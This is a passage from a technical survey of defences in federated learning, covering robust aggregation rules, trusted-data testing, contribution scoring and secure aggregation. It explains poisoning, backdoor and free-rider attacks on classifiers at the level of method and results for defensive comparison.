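Averaging updates in buckets of s reduces the expected squared distance between honest inputs to 1/s of that between honest clients, which makes an aggregation rule less likely to exclude a minority. But one attacker contaminates a whole bucket, so the share of bad inputs can be up to s times the share of attackers among the clients.

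The table shows percentage accuracy when clients hold different digits. The first two columns come from the federation without attackers. In the other two, five of the 25 clients carry out the mimic attack, and all digits are equally common.

| Rule | No attack | No attack, with bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
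| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Bucketing helped every rule that had done badly, although Krum remained poor under the mimic attack. The plain mean did best against that attack even without bucketing, since five extra copies of an honest update do little harm to an average. Centred clipping did almost as well, probably because its radius was large enough to leave most honest updates nearly unchanged. A radius that large would be less of an advantage against attackers who send harmful updates.

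*Fixing by Mixing* proposes nearest-neighbour mixing, which doesn't use random groups. If the operator allows for F bad clients among N, the server replaces each update with the average of the N − F updates closest to it, counting the update itself, and then applies a robust rule to the results.

Here is what both methods do in the clinic example if the operator allows for one bad client:

| | One clinic among ten clients | Three clinics among ten clients |
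|---|---|---|
| Average if everyone is honest | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bucketing in pairs, then median | 1.0 | −0.5 in two-thirds of shuffles, 1.0 in the rest |
| Mixing, then median | 1.0 | 0.33 |

With three clinics, mixing gives a result consistent with one of the possible honest averages. Bucketing is wrong in any single round, but over many rounds its errors average out to 0.0. Neither method helps when there is only one clinic. Bucketing averages that clinic's update with a 1.0 to give −0.5, and mixing changes it to 0.67, but with ten clients the median is 1.0 either way.

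Bucketing's randomness may be a weakness when there are many attackers. *Fixing by Mixing* tested both methods on handwritten digits divided very unevenly among 17 clients, four of them malicious. The table shows each method's accuracy under the worst of five attacks. Without an attack, the plain mean reached 98.0%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
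| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Mixing made a large difference, but even the best result was 19 points below the accuracy without an attack. These figures are the highest accuracies reached at any point in training, so the finished models may have been worse. Bucketing lowered the worst result for the geometric median. If the server puts 17 clients into pairs, with one left over, four attackers can contaminate four of the nine buckets, which is close to half.

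The proven guarantee for mixing is weaker than these results. If a rule has a robustness coefficient of κ, which limits its error relative to the spread of honest updates, mixing first gives a coefficient of at most

8F/(N − F) × (κ + 1)

This reduces the proven limit for Krum from about 6 to 0.6 when one of 100 clients is bad. With two bad clients among 20, the formula gives 6.9, slightly more than the 6.75 for Krum alone. The theorem therefore shows a clear benefit only when bad clients are a small share of the federation.

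### Weights learned during training

The method of Parsa and colleagues, called FedLAW, learns how much weight each client should have. It is meant for federations of institutions. A round has five steps:

1. The server sends out the model, and each client returns an update.
2. The server combines the updates, using the current weights, into a trial model and sends that out.
3. Each client returns its loss on the trial model and a second update.
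4. The server lowers the weights of clients with high losses and raises those of clients whose first update points the same way as the weighted average of the second ones. It then sets all but the s largest weights to zero, caps the others and makes them add up to 1.
5. It combines the first updates again, using the new weights.

The second exchange adds communication, but Parsa and colleagues found that the model learned more per exchange than with the methods they compared it with. The weights usually settled within 20 rounds.

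In tests with 200 clients and unevenly distributed data, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 40% of the clients flipped their labels, while the best alternative, Bulyan, reached 62.2%. When the same share reversed their updates and the data was more uneven, the figures were 59.4% and 56.2%. Against Baruch and colleagues' attack, FedLAW was about level with the strongest alternatives.

These gains would probably not extend to the clinic. FedLAW adjusts a client's weight partly according to the product of the client's update and the weighted average. If the second updates resemble the first, this product is 1.0 × 0.7 = 0.7 for each of the nine similar clients and −2.0 × 0.7 = −1.4 for the clinic. The clinic's loss is also likely to be high, because the model fits the majority better. If the operator allows for one bad client and sets s to nine, the clinic is the obvious one to exclude.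 An attacker could avoid a high loss by reporting a falsely low one. Parsa and colleagues analyse false losses separately and prove a guarantee for that case too.

The paper suggests that learned weights make the model fairer, but it reports only average accuracy and how well the method detects attackers. Its test also divides the clients into ten groups whose members have similar data, so an unusual client probably has about 19 others like it. The test does not show what happens to a client whose data is unlike everyone else's.

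### Penalising clients that are too alike

FoolsGold, a defence that Clement Fung and colleagues proposed in 2018, rests on the opposite assumption from Krum. It is designed for Sybil attacks, in which one attacker controls many fake accounts. These accounts all serve the same goal, so their updates should resemble one another more than those of honest clients with differing data. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far, compares the directions of the totals, and gives less weight to clients whose totals point in nearly the same direction.

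This protects the clinic, since no other client resembles it. The nine clients that send 1.0 lose weight instead, so the method, applied literally, would let the clinic's −2.0 decide the result. Updates with millions of parameters are never identical, but the honest clients at risk are still those with similar data, such as two hospitals that serve the same city. A single attacker who resembles no other client also keeps its full weight.

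The two approaches also fail differently under the mimic attack. Krum favours the copied update and neglects honest clients with other kinds of data. FoolsGold reduces the weight of both the copies and the honest client they copy. A server that applied both rules would risk penalising honest clients for either unusual or typical updates.

### Who loses accuracy

Rance and Svoboda (2025), in *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, studied which groups robust rules disadvantage. They call a model fair if it is about equally accurate for different groups in the data.

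The simplest experiment has six honest clients and no attacker. The clients learn the logical function OR, which takes two inputs and gives 1 if either is 1. One combination of inputs occurs only in the sixth client's data, where it makes up half the examples. The experiment sets both Krum and the trimmed mean to allow for one malicious client, as a cautious operator might.

| Rule | Accuracy on all data | First five clients | Sixth client |
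|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 92% | 100% | 50% |
| Krum | 92% | 100% | 50% |

Only the sixth client loses accuracy. Its special combination makes up only a twelfth of all the data, so overall accuracy drops by just eight points. Some aggregation rules try to improve fairness by giving more weight to clients with high losses, but they could not help here if the robust rule had already removed the sixth client's update.

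Rance and Svoboda argue that a better filter of this kind would not solve the problem, because the update alone doesn't show which function the federation wants to learn. If the federation wanted a different function, one for which the sixth client's answers were wrong, the client could still send the same update, and the server should reject it.

The example is deliberately extreme, and results on real data were milder. Rance and Svoboda divided US census records at random among ten clients. Overall accuracy was 84.8% with Krum, with the trimmed mean and with no defence, but the gap in accuracy between common and uncommon records grew by 0.5 points with Krum and 2.0 with the trimmed mean. A third defence, which clips updates and adds a little noise, widened the gap by 51.7 points and cut overall accuracy to 75.7%. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Krum ranked some honest clients as less trustworthy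 than others round after round, even though the data was randomly distributed.

Going without a defence can also make a model unfair. Rance and Svoboda designed an attack in which one client predicts what the others will send, cancels it out, and substitutes a model that works well only for a chosen group. Without a defence, the attack on the census records widened the gap between the chosen group and everyone else by 53.4 points, while overall accuracy fell by only about three. Krum and the trimmed mean kept the change in the gap below two points. On this dataset, either rule did much less harm than it prevented. Both rules gave less protection on CIFAR-10, where the attack still reduced accuracy from about 92% to 64%.

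The balance is likely to be worse when one hospital in a federation holds all the cases of a disease. Random division gave each client some of the uncommon census records, so excluding one client did not remove them all from training.

Rance and Svoboda also tried rejecting updates that make the model less fair on a set of chosen attributes. On CIFAR-10, this check limited the attack's effect on the gap to 0.3 points. But when six honest clients learned another logical function, and one again held a combination that nobody else had, that client's accuracy was 75% while the others reached 100%. An update that teaches the model something new may make it less accurate or less fair at first, and the server rejects it before the benefit appears. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also uses a fairness score, combined with a small clean dataset on the server.

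## Judging updates by test performance

A server that holds some labelled examples of its own can test an update before accepting it. If the model makes more mistakes on those examples with the update than without it, the server can reject it. An honest client with unusual data is more likely to pass this kind of test, because its update doesn't have to resemble the others.

### Testing the model with and without each client

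*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) introduced two rules for rejecting updates based on their effect on test performance, measured on a small trusted dataset. In error-rate rejection, the server aggregates the updates with and without each client's update and measures both models' error rates on the trusted examples. If the error rate is 12% with the update and 10% without it, the update has raised the error rate by two percentage points. The server discards the updates that raise the error rate most, up to the estimated number of malicious clients, and aggregates the rest. Loss-based rejection works the same way but compares losses.

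The paper tested both rules on handwritten digits, with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and 100 trusted images. The table gives error rates in per cent. The first row shows results under an attack designed for Krum, and the other two rows show results under one designed for the trimmed mean.

| Rule | No attack | Attack | Attack, with error-rate rejection | Attack, with loss-based rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
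| Krum | 14 | 72 | 62 | 58 |
| Trimmed mean | 12 | 23 | 21 | 12 |
| Median | 13 | 19 | 25 | 13 |

Loss probably worked better than error rate because it is a finer measure. On 100 images, the error rate can change only in steps of one percentage point, and one update among 100 may not change any answers. Loss also reflects small changes in the model's confidence. With the median, error-rate rejection made the results worse, and the paper suggests that it sometimes removed honest updates.

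Neither rule protected Krum, probably because of how the rules compare models. Krum applies only one update, and the attackers send false updates that are nearly identical. If the server leaves out the update Krum chose, Krum picks another just like it. The models with and without the first update are then equally bad, so the test doesn't detect the damage.

### FLTrust

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, use the trusted data differently. In each round the server trains on its own examples, as a client would, and obtains an update g₀. It then gives each client's update g_i a trust score based on the angle between the two:

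trust_i = max(0, cosine of the angle between g_i and g₀)

The cosine is 1 for updates that point the same way, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The server rescales every update to the length of g₀ and takes a weighted average:

new update = Σ trust_i × (‖g₀‖ / ‖g_i‖) × g_i, divided by Σ trust_i

FLTrust is therefore a hybrid. Like the rejection rules, it relies on trusted data that attackers can't touch, but it never runs a client's model on that data. It uses the data to produce a reference and compares updates with it, as a distance rule does.

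Suppose a model has two parameters and the server's own update is (1, 0).

| Client | Update | Trust score | Update after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| C | (0, 5) | 0 | Ignored |
| D | (−10, 0) | 0 | Ignored |

The result is (0.85, 0.30). The crude attacker, D, has no effect. FLTrust gives client B the same weight whether it is an honest client with somewhat different data or an attacker hiding a backdoor in the second parameter. Client C has no influence, because training on the server's examples did not change the second parameter. If C is a clinic whose patients have a disease missing from the server's data, the model learns nothing from the clinic.

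In the paper that introduced it, FLTrust was tested with 100 trusted examples. On CIFAR-10, with 20 malicious clients among 100, its error rate stayed between 18% and 20% under every attack, compared with 16% for plain averaging without an attack. The median's error rate reached 82% under the worst attack. On handwritten digits, FLTrust remained accurate even when 90% of clients were malicious, which no rule that depends on an honest majority could do.

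These results depend on trusted data that resembles the clients' data. Cao and colleagues also drew a growing share of the server's examples from a single class. Here are the error rates on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 90%:

| Share of trusted examples from one class | No attack | Attack designed for FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 21% | 68% |
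| 80% | 90% | 90% |

FLTrust tolerates moderate imbalance, but at 80% the model fails even without an attacker. *FoggyTrust* (2026) similarly warns that FLTrust may distrust honest clients whose data differs from the server's, and tries to use similarities within local groups of clients instead. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) reports that its method, BR-DRAG, beats FLTrust even when BR-DRAG's trusted data lacks three classes and FLTrust's is complete. However, its tests of how much trusted data BR-DRAG needs used 2,000 to 6,000 examples, far more than the 100 that make FLTrust attractive.

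Whether an operator can obtain suitable examples depends on the task. Cao and colleagues point out that Google had employees type on its keyboard to create such examples. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), the provider trains an image model on clean data before the federation starts and keeps 100 images per class. A server with no data could let a third party hold the examples and audit the updates, but *FL-OA* (2026) notes that the auditor's data may also differ from the clients'.

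### Tests with very little data

A small test set gives a noisy score. If a model's true error rate is 10%, its measured rate on 100 random examples is typically off by about three points, so the server can't reliably tell a model with a 10% error rate from one with 12%.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *FedGraM*, avoid counting errors and need only one example per class. Most of a neural network's layers turn an input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and the last layers turn the embedding into a label. A good classifier gives different classes clearly different embeddings. The server therefore does the following for each client's model:

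1. It runs the examples through the model and rescales each embedding to length 1.
2. It puts the cosine between every pair of embeddings in a table, called a Gram matrix.
3. It takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries as the model's score.

If the embeddings of two classes have a cosine similarity of 0.1, the score is √(1 + 1 + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 1.42. If the model hardly separates the classes and the similarity is 0.9, the score is 1.90. The server discards the 30% of models with the highest scores and averages the others.

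In a simulation with 500 clients, 15% of them malicious, FedGraM reached 73.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the Min-Max attack, compared with 48.5% for a version of error-rate rejection. Under Baruch and colleagues' attack, the figures were 72.6% and 62.4%. These are the highest accuracies reached during training, so the finished models may have been less accurate.

The score depends only on the layers that produce embeddings, so an attacker could corrupt only the last layers and make the model mislabel everything without changing its score. The defence also discards a fixed 30% of models, so when 10% of clients are malicious, at least two-thirds of the models discarded in a typical round come from honest clients. An honest client that has seen only a few classes is probably more likely to have its model discarded.

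In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) let the number of rejected models vary. The server computes the loss of each client's model on trusted data, sorts the losses into a low group and a high group, and averages the models in the low group. It doesn't need to know how many clients are malicious, and in principle one honest client is enough. If the server kept only the model with the lowest loss, an attacker would need a model that did at least as well on the trusted data to displace the honest client's model.

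But the sorting always produces two groups unless all the losses are equal, so the server rejects at least one client even when all of them are honest. If nine clients have losses between 0.30 and 0.34 and the tenth, a clinic with unusual patients, has a loss of 0.60, the server rejects the clinic. Kritharakis and colleagues assume that honest clients have similar data, which would make such a gap suspicious.

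### Clients as testers

Clients have far more test data than the server, and it includes kinds of example that the server lacks. In peer-to-peer learning, clients have to do the testing because there is no server. Under the RD-SVM rule, for instance, each user uses its own data to test the models it receives and rejects any with a higher loss than its current model. A server can also send a trial model to clients for testing, as in FedLAW, where the server requests a loss from every client.

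Suppose a trial model scores 95% at nine hospitals and 40% at a clinic. The average of 89.5% looks acceptable despite the clinic's low score, so the server should look at the scores separately. The model may fail the clinic's patients, or the clinic may be reporting a false score to block a good model. The server can't check which, because the test data is as private as the training data. Client testing therefore finds more failures than a central test, but it also lets attackers influence which updates are accepted.

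### What a good score can hide

An operator who chooses between models by test score can end up with one that has a backdoor. Cao and colleagues trained a digit classifier with the plain average while malicious clients planted a backdoor. The finished model made errors on 2% of ordinary test images, compared with 4% for a model that nobody had attacked, but it gave the attackers' chosen answer on every image that carried their trigger.

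The trigger wasn't in the test set, and an operator can't add a trigger that it doesn't know about. FLTrust cut the backdoor's success rate to 3% or less on all six datasets, but the attackers had multiplied their updates by the number of clients, which FLTrust's rescaling cancels. The attack that Cao and colleagues designed for FLTrust was meant to raise the general error rate, so it provides little evidence about a backdoor designed to get past the trust score.

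An average error rate can also hide failures on cases that the test includes. In the diabetes experiment by Raynal and Troncoso, models that always answered "no diabetes" matched the original study's best error rate of 32%. The attack targeted distance-based rules, so it doesn't show that attackers can beat a test-based defence. But a server that tests updates by their error rate could miss the same failure.

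If a test set contains 100 patients, 32 of them with diabetes, a model that always answers "no" makes 32 mistakes and detects no cases. Another model might detect 20 of the 32 cases and wrongly diagnose 20 healthy people, which also makes 32 mistakes (12 missed cases and 20 false diagnoses). A server that compared error rates would rate the two models equally, although only the second is useful for screening.

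Scoring groups of people separately solves part of this problem. Li and colleagues designed GuardFed for attackers who swap recorded attributes such as sex in their data, which can harm one group while overall accuracy changes little. One of their measures is the difference between two groups in recall, the share of true cases that the model detects. If the model detects 90% of the men with diabetes and 60% of the women, the difference is 30 points. But a model that always predicts "no diabetes" detects 0% of the cases in both groups, so the difference is zero and the model looks perfectly fair. The operator would therefore also need to check overall recall.

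### Can a good tester still have something to learn?

Raynal and Troncoso make a more general objection to testing, which parallels their theorem about distance. They argue that a participant with good enough data to judge updates accurately could train a good model on that data alone, so one that needs the others' help can't judge their updates accurately. They state as a theorem that a participant's ability to recognise harmful updates is proportional to its ability to learn without help.

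The proof sketch starts from a standard result. A dataset is representative if, for every model that training could produce, the average loss on the dataset is within ε of the true average loss. The model with the lowest loss on such a dataset has a true loss at most 2ε above the best possible, since the dataset can understate the chosen model's loss by at most ε and overstate the best model's loss by at most ε. A dataset that is good for testing these models is therefore also good for training. If another participant has examples of a kind that the tester lacks, the tester can neither learn that kind nor judge updates that concern it.

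The second half of the argument is convincing, and FLTrust's failure with badly skewed data fits it. The first half asks for more than a tester needs. A tester has to measure only the models in front of it, whereas the result about training requires accurate measurements of every model that training could produce. By a standard inequality due to Hoeffding, the number of random examples needed to measure the error rates of N fixed models to within ε, with 95% confidence in all of them at once, is at most

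ln(40N) / (2ε²)

For 100 models and a margin of five percentage points, the formula gives about 1,660 examples. The number of parameters doesn't appear in it, so the figure is the same for a small model as for one with billions of parameters. A hospital with 1,660 reliably diagnosed scans could pick out the bad models among a hundred, but might well be unable to train a good one from so few.

Experiments support this. When the FLTrust server trained on its 100 digit images alone, its model had an error rate of 21%. With the clients' updates, the error rate was 5%, and it never exceeded 6% under attack. The 100 images were enough to judge which updates to trust, even though they were too few to train an accurate model. Loss-based rejection gives similar evidence. It uses images only for testing, and 100 were enough to undo the attack on the trimmed mean.

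Someone who can recognise good work may therefore still need help to produce it, but smaller differences take more examples to detect. The number grows with 1/ε², so detecting a difference of half a point would take about 166,000 examples, and a hospital with that many scans might not need partners. An attacker who does a little damage in every round could stay below what a small test can detect. The formula also assumes that nobody chose the models with the test examples in mind. If the server reuses the same examples for hundreds of rounds, attackers can learn something about them by seeing which updates it accepts.

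Raynal and Troncoso tested their claim on handwritten digits with ten participants, all honest. They counted an update as harmful if it made the model worse on the whole dataset, and measured how often one participant, the tester, could detect this from its own data. When the tester had a random tenth of the training images, it accepted 32% of harmful updates under RD-SVM and 37% under error-rate rejection. It did better with more data, and worse when its data had no examples of some digits.

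They expect a deliberate attacker to get through more often. That seems right for attacks that harm performance on kinds of input missing from the tester's data, but less so for attacks that harm performance generally. Honest clients' harmful updates probably did little damage, so many of the decisions would have been close, and mistakes in such cases do little harm. The tester also had about 6,000 images, enough on their own to train a fairly good digit classifier. It had little left to learn and still misjudged a third of the harmful updates, which one wouldn't expect from the theorem.

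### Dividing the credit

Some federations want to know how much each client contributed, perhaps to share profits. *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MELLODDY, a drug-discovery project in which competing pharmaceutical companies trained models together. Sharing profits requires a numerical value for each update, whereas filtering only requires deciding whether the update is acceptable.

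The best-known method is the Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games. It gives each client its average marginal contribution, meaning the improvement when the client joins a group, averaged over all the groups it could join. For K clients,

Shapley value of k = (1/K) × Σ [v(S with k) − v(S)] / (number of groups the size of S that exclude k)

Here v is the test score of a model trained by a group, and the sum runs over every group S that doesn't contain k, including the empty one.

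Suppose hospitals A and B have similar patients and hospital C has different ones. The table shows how far each group's model improves on guessing, in percentage points.

| Group | Improvement |
|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 60 |
| C alone | 18 |
| A and B | 66 |
| A and C, or B and C | 78 |
| All three | 84 |

Hospital A adds 60 points to an empty group. When one other hospital is already in the group, A adds 6 points if it is B and 60 if it is C, which averages 33. When both are in the group, A adds 6. Averaging across the three group sizes gives A a Shapley value of (60 + 33 + 6)/3 = 33, and B's is the same. C adds 18 points to any group, so its value is 18. The three values add up to 84, the whole improvement.

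A simpler method, leave-one-out, measures only how much worse the full model would be without each client. It gives A and B 6 points each and C 18, which reverses the ranking. A and B get little credit because either can replace the other, and error-rate rejection probably failed to protect Krum for the same reason. Leave-one-out is a reasonable way to judge which clients the federation could most easily lose, but a poor way to share profits, since it accounts for only 30 of the 84 points.

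The Shapley value is the only method that satisfies four conditions at once. The values must add up to the total, clients that contribute equally must get equal credit, a client that adds nothing must get nothing, and scores for separate tasks must add together. These conditions don't ensure that the test is a good one. If the test set contained no patients like C's, C's measured contribution could be zero, and its Shapley value would then be zero too.

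The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of clients. Three clients can form eight groups, counting the empty one, but 20 can form more than a million. Practical versions therefore combine the updates from each round instead of training a new model for every group, and sample only some of the orders in which clients could join. One such method, GTG-Shapley, also skips rounds in which the model hardly improves. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that both the approximations and the randomness of training make the scores uncertain.

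Pejo and colleagues found that the aggregation rule can also change the scores substantially. Krum, for example, chooses one update, so leaving out any other will often make no difference, and an honest client that did useful work may get no credit. A federation that adopts a robust rule for security could therefore unintentionally change its members' shares of the profits.

### Credit without work

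When clients are paid according to a score, they have a reason to aim for the score, which is another case of adversarial Goodhart. Suppose that only A and C are in the federation, with values of 60 and 18, and that B joins with no data and sends a copy of A's update. The copy adds nothing to any group that contains A, but the test results don't show which of the two did the work. The Shapley values become 30 for A, 30 for B and 18 for C. Because equal contributions earn equal credit, half of A's share goes to a free rider, a client that collects the benefits of the federation without doing its part.

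In a federation with a server, B normally can't see A's update, but it receives the shared model in every round. *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) showed that this is enough for an attack. The attacker stores the last few versions of the model, predicts the next one from how the parameters have changed, and sends an update that moves the model towards the prediction. If a parameter has risen from 1.0 to 1.4 to 1.7, a simple forecast puts it at about 1.9, so the client sends +0.2. This takes much less computing than training. The attacker knows which scoring method the server uses but not the server's test data or the other clients' updates.

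The forged updates earned undeserved credit under all five scoring methods that Xu and colleagues tried, on three image datasets, when the clients' data differed. Some of those methods compare a client's update with the combined one, so a good forecast of the combined update scores well. It can probably earn credit on a test too, because adding the combined update to a small group of clients with unusual data is likely to improve that group's model. Six countermeasures, including versions of Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, didn't stop the attack. Those two rules screen for updates unlike the rest, and the forged updates are designed to be typical.

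The accuracy of the final model hardly changed, so an operator watching it would have had no reason to suspect anything. Sending forecasts is tolerable while most clients still train, but a forecast contains no new information. If nine clients in ten sent forecasts, the federation would be paying every client while the model learned from only a tenth of them.

Clients can also attack a rival's score. Pejo and colleagues designed one attack that raises the attacker's own score and another that lowers a chosen competitor's, and they report that both worked across several datasets and scoring methods. They found only three earlier papers on manipulating such scores without damaging the model, so defences have had little testing.

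Scores based on similarity are the easiest to game, and they penalise unusual clients the most. In the federation of nine similar clients and a clinic, a free rider that sent last round's average would get the maximum score because its update would point the same way as this round's average. The clinic would get the lowest score, even though it is the only source of data on its disease.

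## Checking updates that must stay secret

Most of the filters described so far require the server to see each client's update or model separately. Many federations try to prevent this, because an update can reveal the data used to compute it.

### How masks hide an update

Suppose a hospital trains a simple model on one patient, who is 70 years old and weighs 80 kg. The model makes a prediction by multiplying each input by a parameter and adding a constant. One gradient step changes each parameter in proportion to the prediction error times its input, and changes the constant in proportion to the error alone. If the three changes are 35, 40 and 0.5, anyone who sees them can divide the first two by the third and recover 70 and 80.

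Private training data is harder to reconstruct from an update when the model is a deep network or trains on many patients at once. But *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) cites several studies that reconstructed such data from updates.

Secure aggregation hides each update behind random numbers, called masks, that cancel in the sum. Suppose clients A, B and C want to send 1, 2 and 4, and all arithmetic wraps round at 100, so 107 counts as 7. Each pair agrees on a secret number: 30 for A and B, 55 for A and C, and 80 for B and C. One client in each pair adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it.

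| Client | Update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +30, +55 | 86 |
| B | 2 | −30, +80 | 52 |
| C | 4 | −55, −80 | 69 |
| Sum | 7 | 0 | 207, which wraps to 7 |

The masks are random, so the 86 from client A could hide any update equally well. A real system masks every parameter this way.

If C loses its connection before sending anything, its masks no longer cancel, and the server gets 86 + 52 = 138, or 38 after wrapping. The clients therefore exchange backup information beforehand so that the others can help the server reconstruct C's masks. Subtracting 55 and 80 and wrapping again gives 3, the correct sum for A and B.

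The sum can still reveal information about individual updates. If A and B work together, they can subtract their own updates from 7 and learn that C sent 4. Secure aggregation therefore protects a client better when many honest clients take part in the same round.

### What the server can no longer check

Suppose C is malicious and sends 60 instead of 4. After masking, the server receives 86, 52 and 25, which look as random as the first three numbers. The sum is 63. The server can't take a median, run Krum or leave out one client to see whether the model improves, because the total is the only unmasked value it has.

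The server can still test the finished model or change how it applies the total. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) lists several such defences. One updates only the parameters with the largest total changes, and another trains several models on random groups of clients and takes a vote among their predictions. These methods work with secure aggregation, but a server that finds the total of 63 suspicious can't tell which of the three clients to remove.

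A malicious client can also corrupt the sum by using the wrong masks. The original protocol protects clients' privacy but doesn't guarantee a correct total if some of them cheat.

In principle, the clients could run any filter on encrypted updates. Lycklama and colleagues think most filters would need far too many computing resources for this, so they start with one of the simplest checks, a limit on the length of each update.

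### Proving that an update is short

Their system, RoFL, uses zero-knowledge proofs. Such a proof convinces the server that a statement about a hidden number is true without revealing anything else about the number. A round works as follows:

1. The client commits to every parameter change, which fixes the value while keeping it hidden. For a change w and a mask r, the commitment is the pair (gʷhʳ, gʳ), where g and h are public.
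2. The client attaches a proof that its update is within the limit.
3. The server checks the proofs and rejects any update that fails.
4. It multiplies the remaining commitments together. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the product contains the sum of the updates and the sum of the masks.
5. It obtains the sum of the masks through secure aggregation, checks it against the second half of the commitments, and removes it to recover the sum of the updates.

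The last step also reveals whether anyone used the wrong masks. If so, the server abandons the round and tries another group of clients.

An update that is too long can appear to meet a limit on length because the arithmetic wraps round. If it wraps at 101, the update (10, 1) has a squared length of 10² + 1² = 101, which counts as 0. The client must therefore also prove that each change in the update is small enough to prevent this.

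For an update with 262,000 parameters, the proof of length took 157 seconds on a fast computer and 514 on a slower one. The client had to upload 75 MB, 72 times as much as without any protection. Lycklama and colleagues also timed whole training rounds with 48 clients:

| Method | Image model, 273,000 parameters | Text model, 818,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation alone | 21 s | 881 s |
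| With a proof of length | 2,250 s (estimated) | 5,623 s (estimated) |
| With a proof of length for a compressed update | 208 s | Not reported |
| With spot checks on the size of individual changes | 131 s | 1,114 s |

Compression reduced the image model's accuracy from 86% to 82%. The spot checks barely reduced accuracy, but they limit the size of each parameter change, not the length of the whole update. The server chooses which parameters to check after the client has committed to all of them. If at least 0.5% of the changes are too large, a random sample of about 3,700 will miss them all only once in 100 million attempts. A single oversized change among 262,000 would escape such a sample about 99% of the time, although an attacker would find it hard to do much with one parameter.

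RoFL keeps updates private even if the server is malicious and colludes with some clients, but it guarantees a correct total only if the server follows the protocol.

The operator also has to choose the limit on an update's length. Lycklama and colleagues let clients report the lengths of their updates, then set the limit at 1.5 times the median, a value that a minority of false reports can't move far.

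With this limit, an attacker could no longer replace the model in a single round. An attacker with one client in every round failed to plant a backdoor on common inputs, such as ordinary images of the digit seven. But backdoors on rare inputs, including the Southwest planes used by Wang and colleagues, reached 50% success after 75 rounds for digits and 500 for photographs. Adding a small pixel pattern to common images made them rare enough for the attack to work better on them too. Clients could also plant such backdoors by following the agreed training procedure on false examples, and their proofs would have been valid.

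### Clients that check one another

EIFFeL, a system by Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, can enforce any rule on a single update that the server can express in additions and multiplications with public constants. Such a rule can limit an update's length, its distance from a reference update, or its angle to the last change in the shared model.

The clients check one another's updates using pieces that reveal nothing on their own. To share the number 7, a client might choose a random slope of 3 and send client x the value 7 + 3x, so clients 1, 2, 3 and 4 receive 10, 13, 16 and 19. One value could belong to a line with any starting point, but two values determine the line and reveal the 7. If client 3 falsely reports 20, the other three values still lie on one line, so the server can correct the error. To protect the secret from more than one dishonest client, the system uses a curve that takes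 more points to determine.

Each client splits its update and a proof in this way. The other clients summarise their pieces, and the server combines these short summaries to check whether the update passes. The clients then add up their pieces of all the accepted updates, which lets the server reconstruct the total but not the individual updates.

This works if fewer than about a third of the clients are malicious. Between a third and a half, the system can detect bad updates but can't remove them.

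With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, a round took 2.4 seconds for updates compressed to 1,000 values. For an image model with 273,000 parameters, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compressed updates to 10,000 values. A round then took 20.5 seconds and used 132 MB of traffic per client, and accuracy was about 7% lower than when the same check ran on unprotected updates. The overhead grows roughly with the square of the number of clients, so the method suits a few hundred clients better than thousands.

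One criticism of RoFL is that it has to abandon a round when it finds a bad update, because the masks cancel only if every client is included, and that an attacker could use this to block training. Lycklama and colleagues, who designed RoFL, say the server discards the bad update and flags the client. However, in a faster version, the server starts the next round before it has checked all the proofs, and has to reset the model if one fails. EIFFeL was designed to remove bad updates and continue.

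EIFFeL guarantees that every honest client's update will be included, but it counts a client as honest only if its update passes the check. A clinic with unusual patients could therefore follow every instruction and still have its update excluded. The experiments set the check's limits using 10,000 public examples, so the risk would be greater for a clinic if those examples include no patients like its own.

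The system also can't run Krum, because Krum compares updates with one another. BREA, an earlier system, can run Krum, but it reveals the distances between all pairs of clients' updates.

### Splitting the work among several servers

A federation with more than one server can use simpler methods. A client whose update is 7 could split it into 40 and 67, which add up to 7 if the arithmetic wraps at 100, and send one number to each of two servers. Neither server learns the update unless they share the numbers they received.

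Lycklama and colleagues agree that this is more efficient than single-server proofs. But companies told them it was hard to arrange, even with an outside non-profit running one server. Two servers run by the same company offer little protection from that company.

*SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of splitting to test updates on clients' private data. Each client splits its update and a random sample of its training data among several computers, which may be servers or clients' own machines. Together, the computers calculate how well each client's model does on other clients' samples, without seeing the models, the samples or the scores.

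If the operator allows for m malicious clients, the system tests each model on samples from 2m + 1 clients. With ten malicious clients among 100, it uses 21 samples for each model, or 2,100 tests per round. The score on each test is the model's gain in accuracy over the current shared model. For each model, the system discards the five highest and five lowest scores and averages the other 11. It then keeps the 90 models with the best averages. It also rejects updates that are much longer than the median. Choi and colleagues describe the overhead as reasonable and say that running the calculations in parallel can reduce it considerably.

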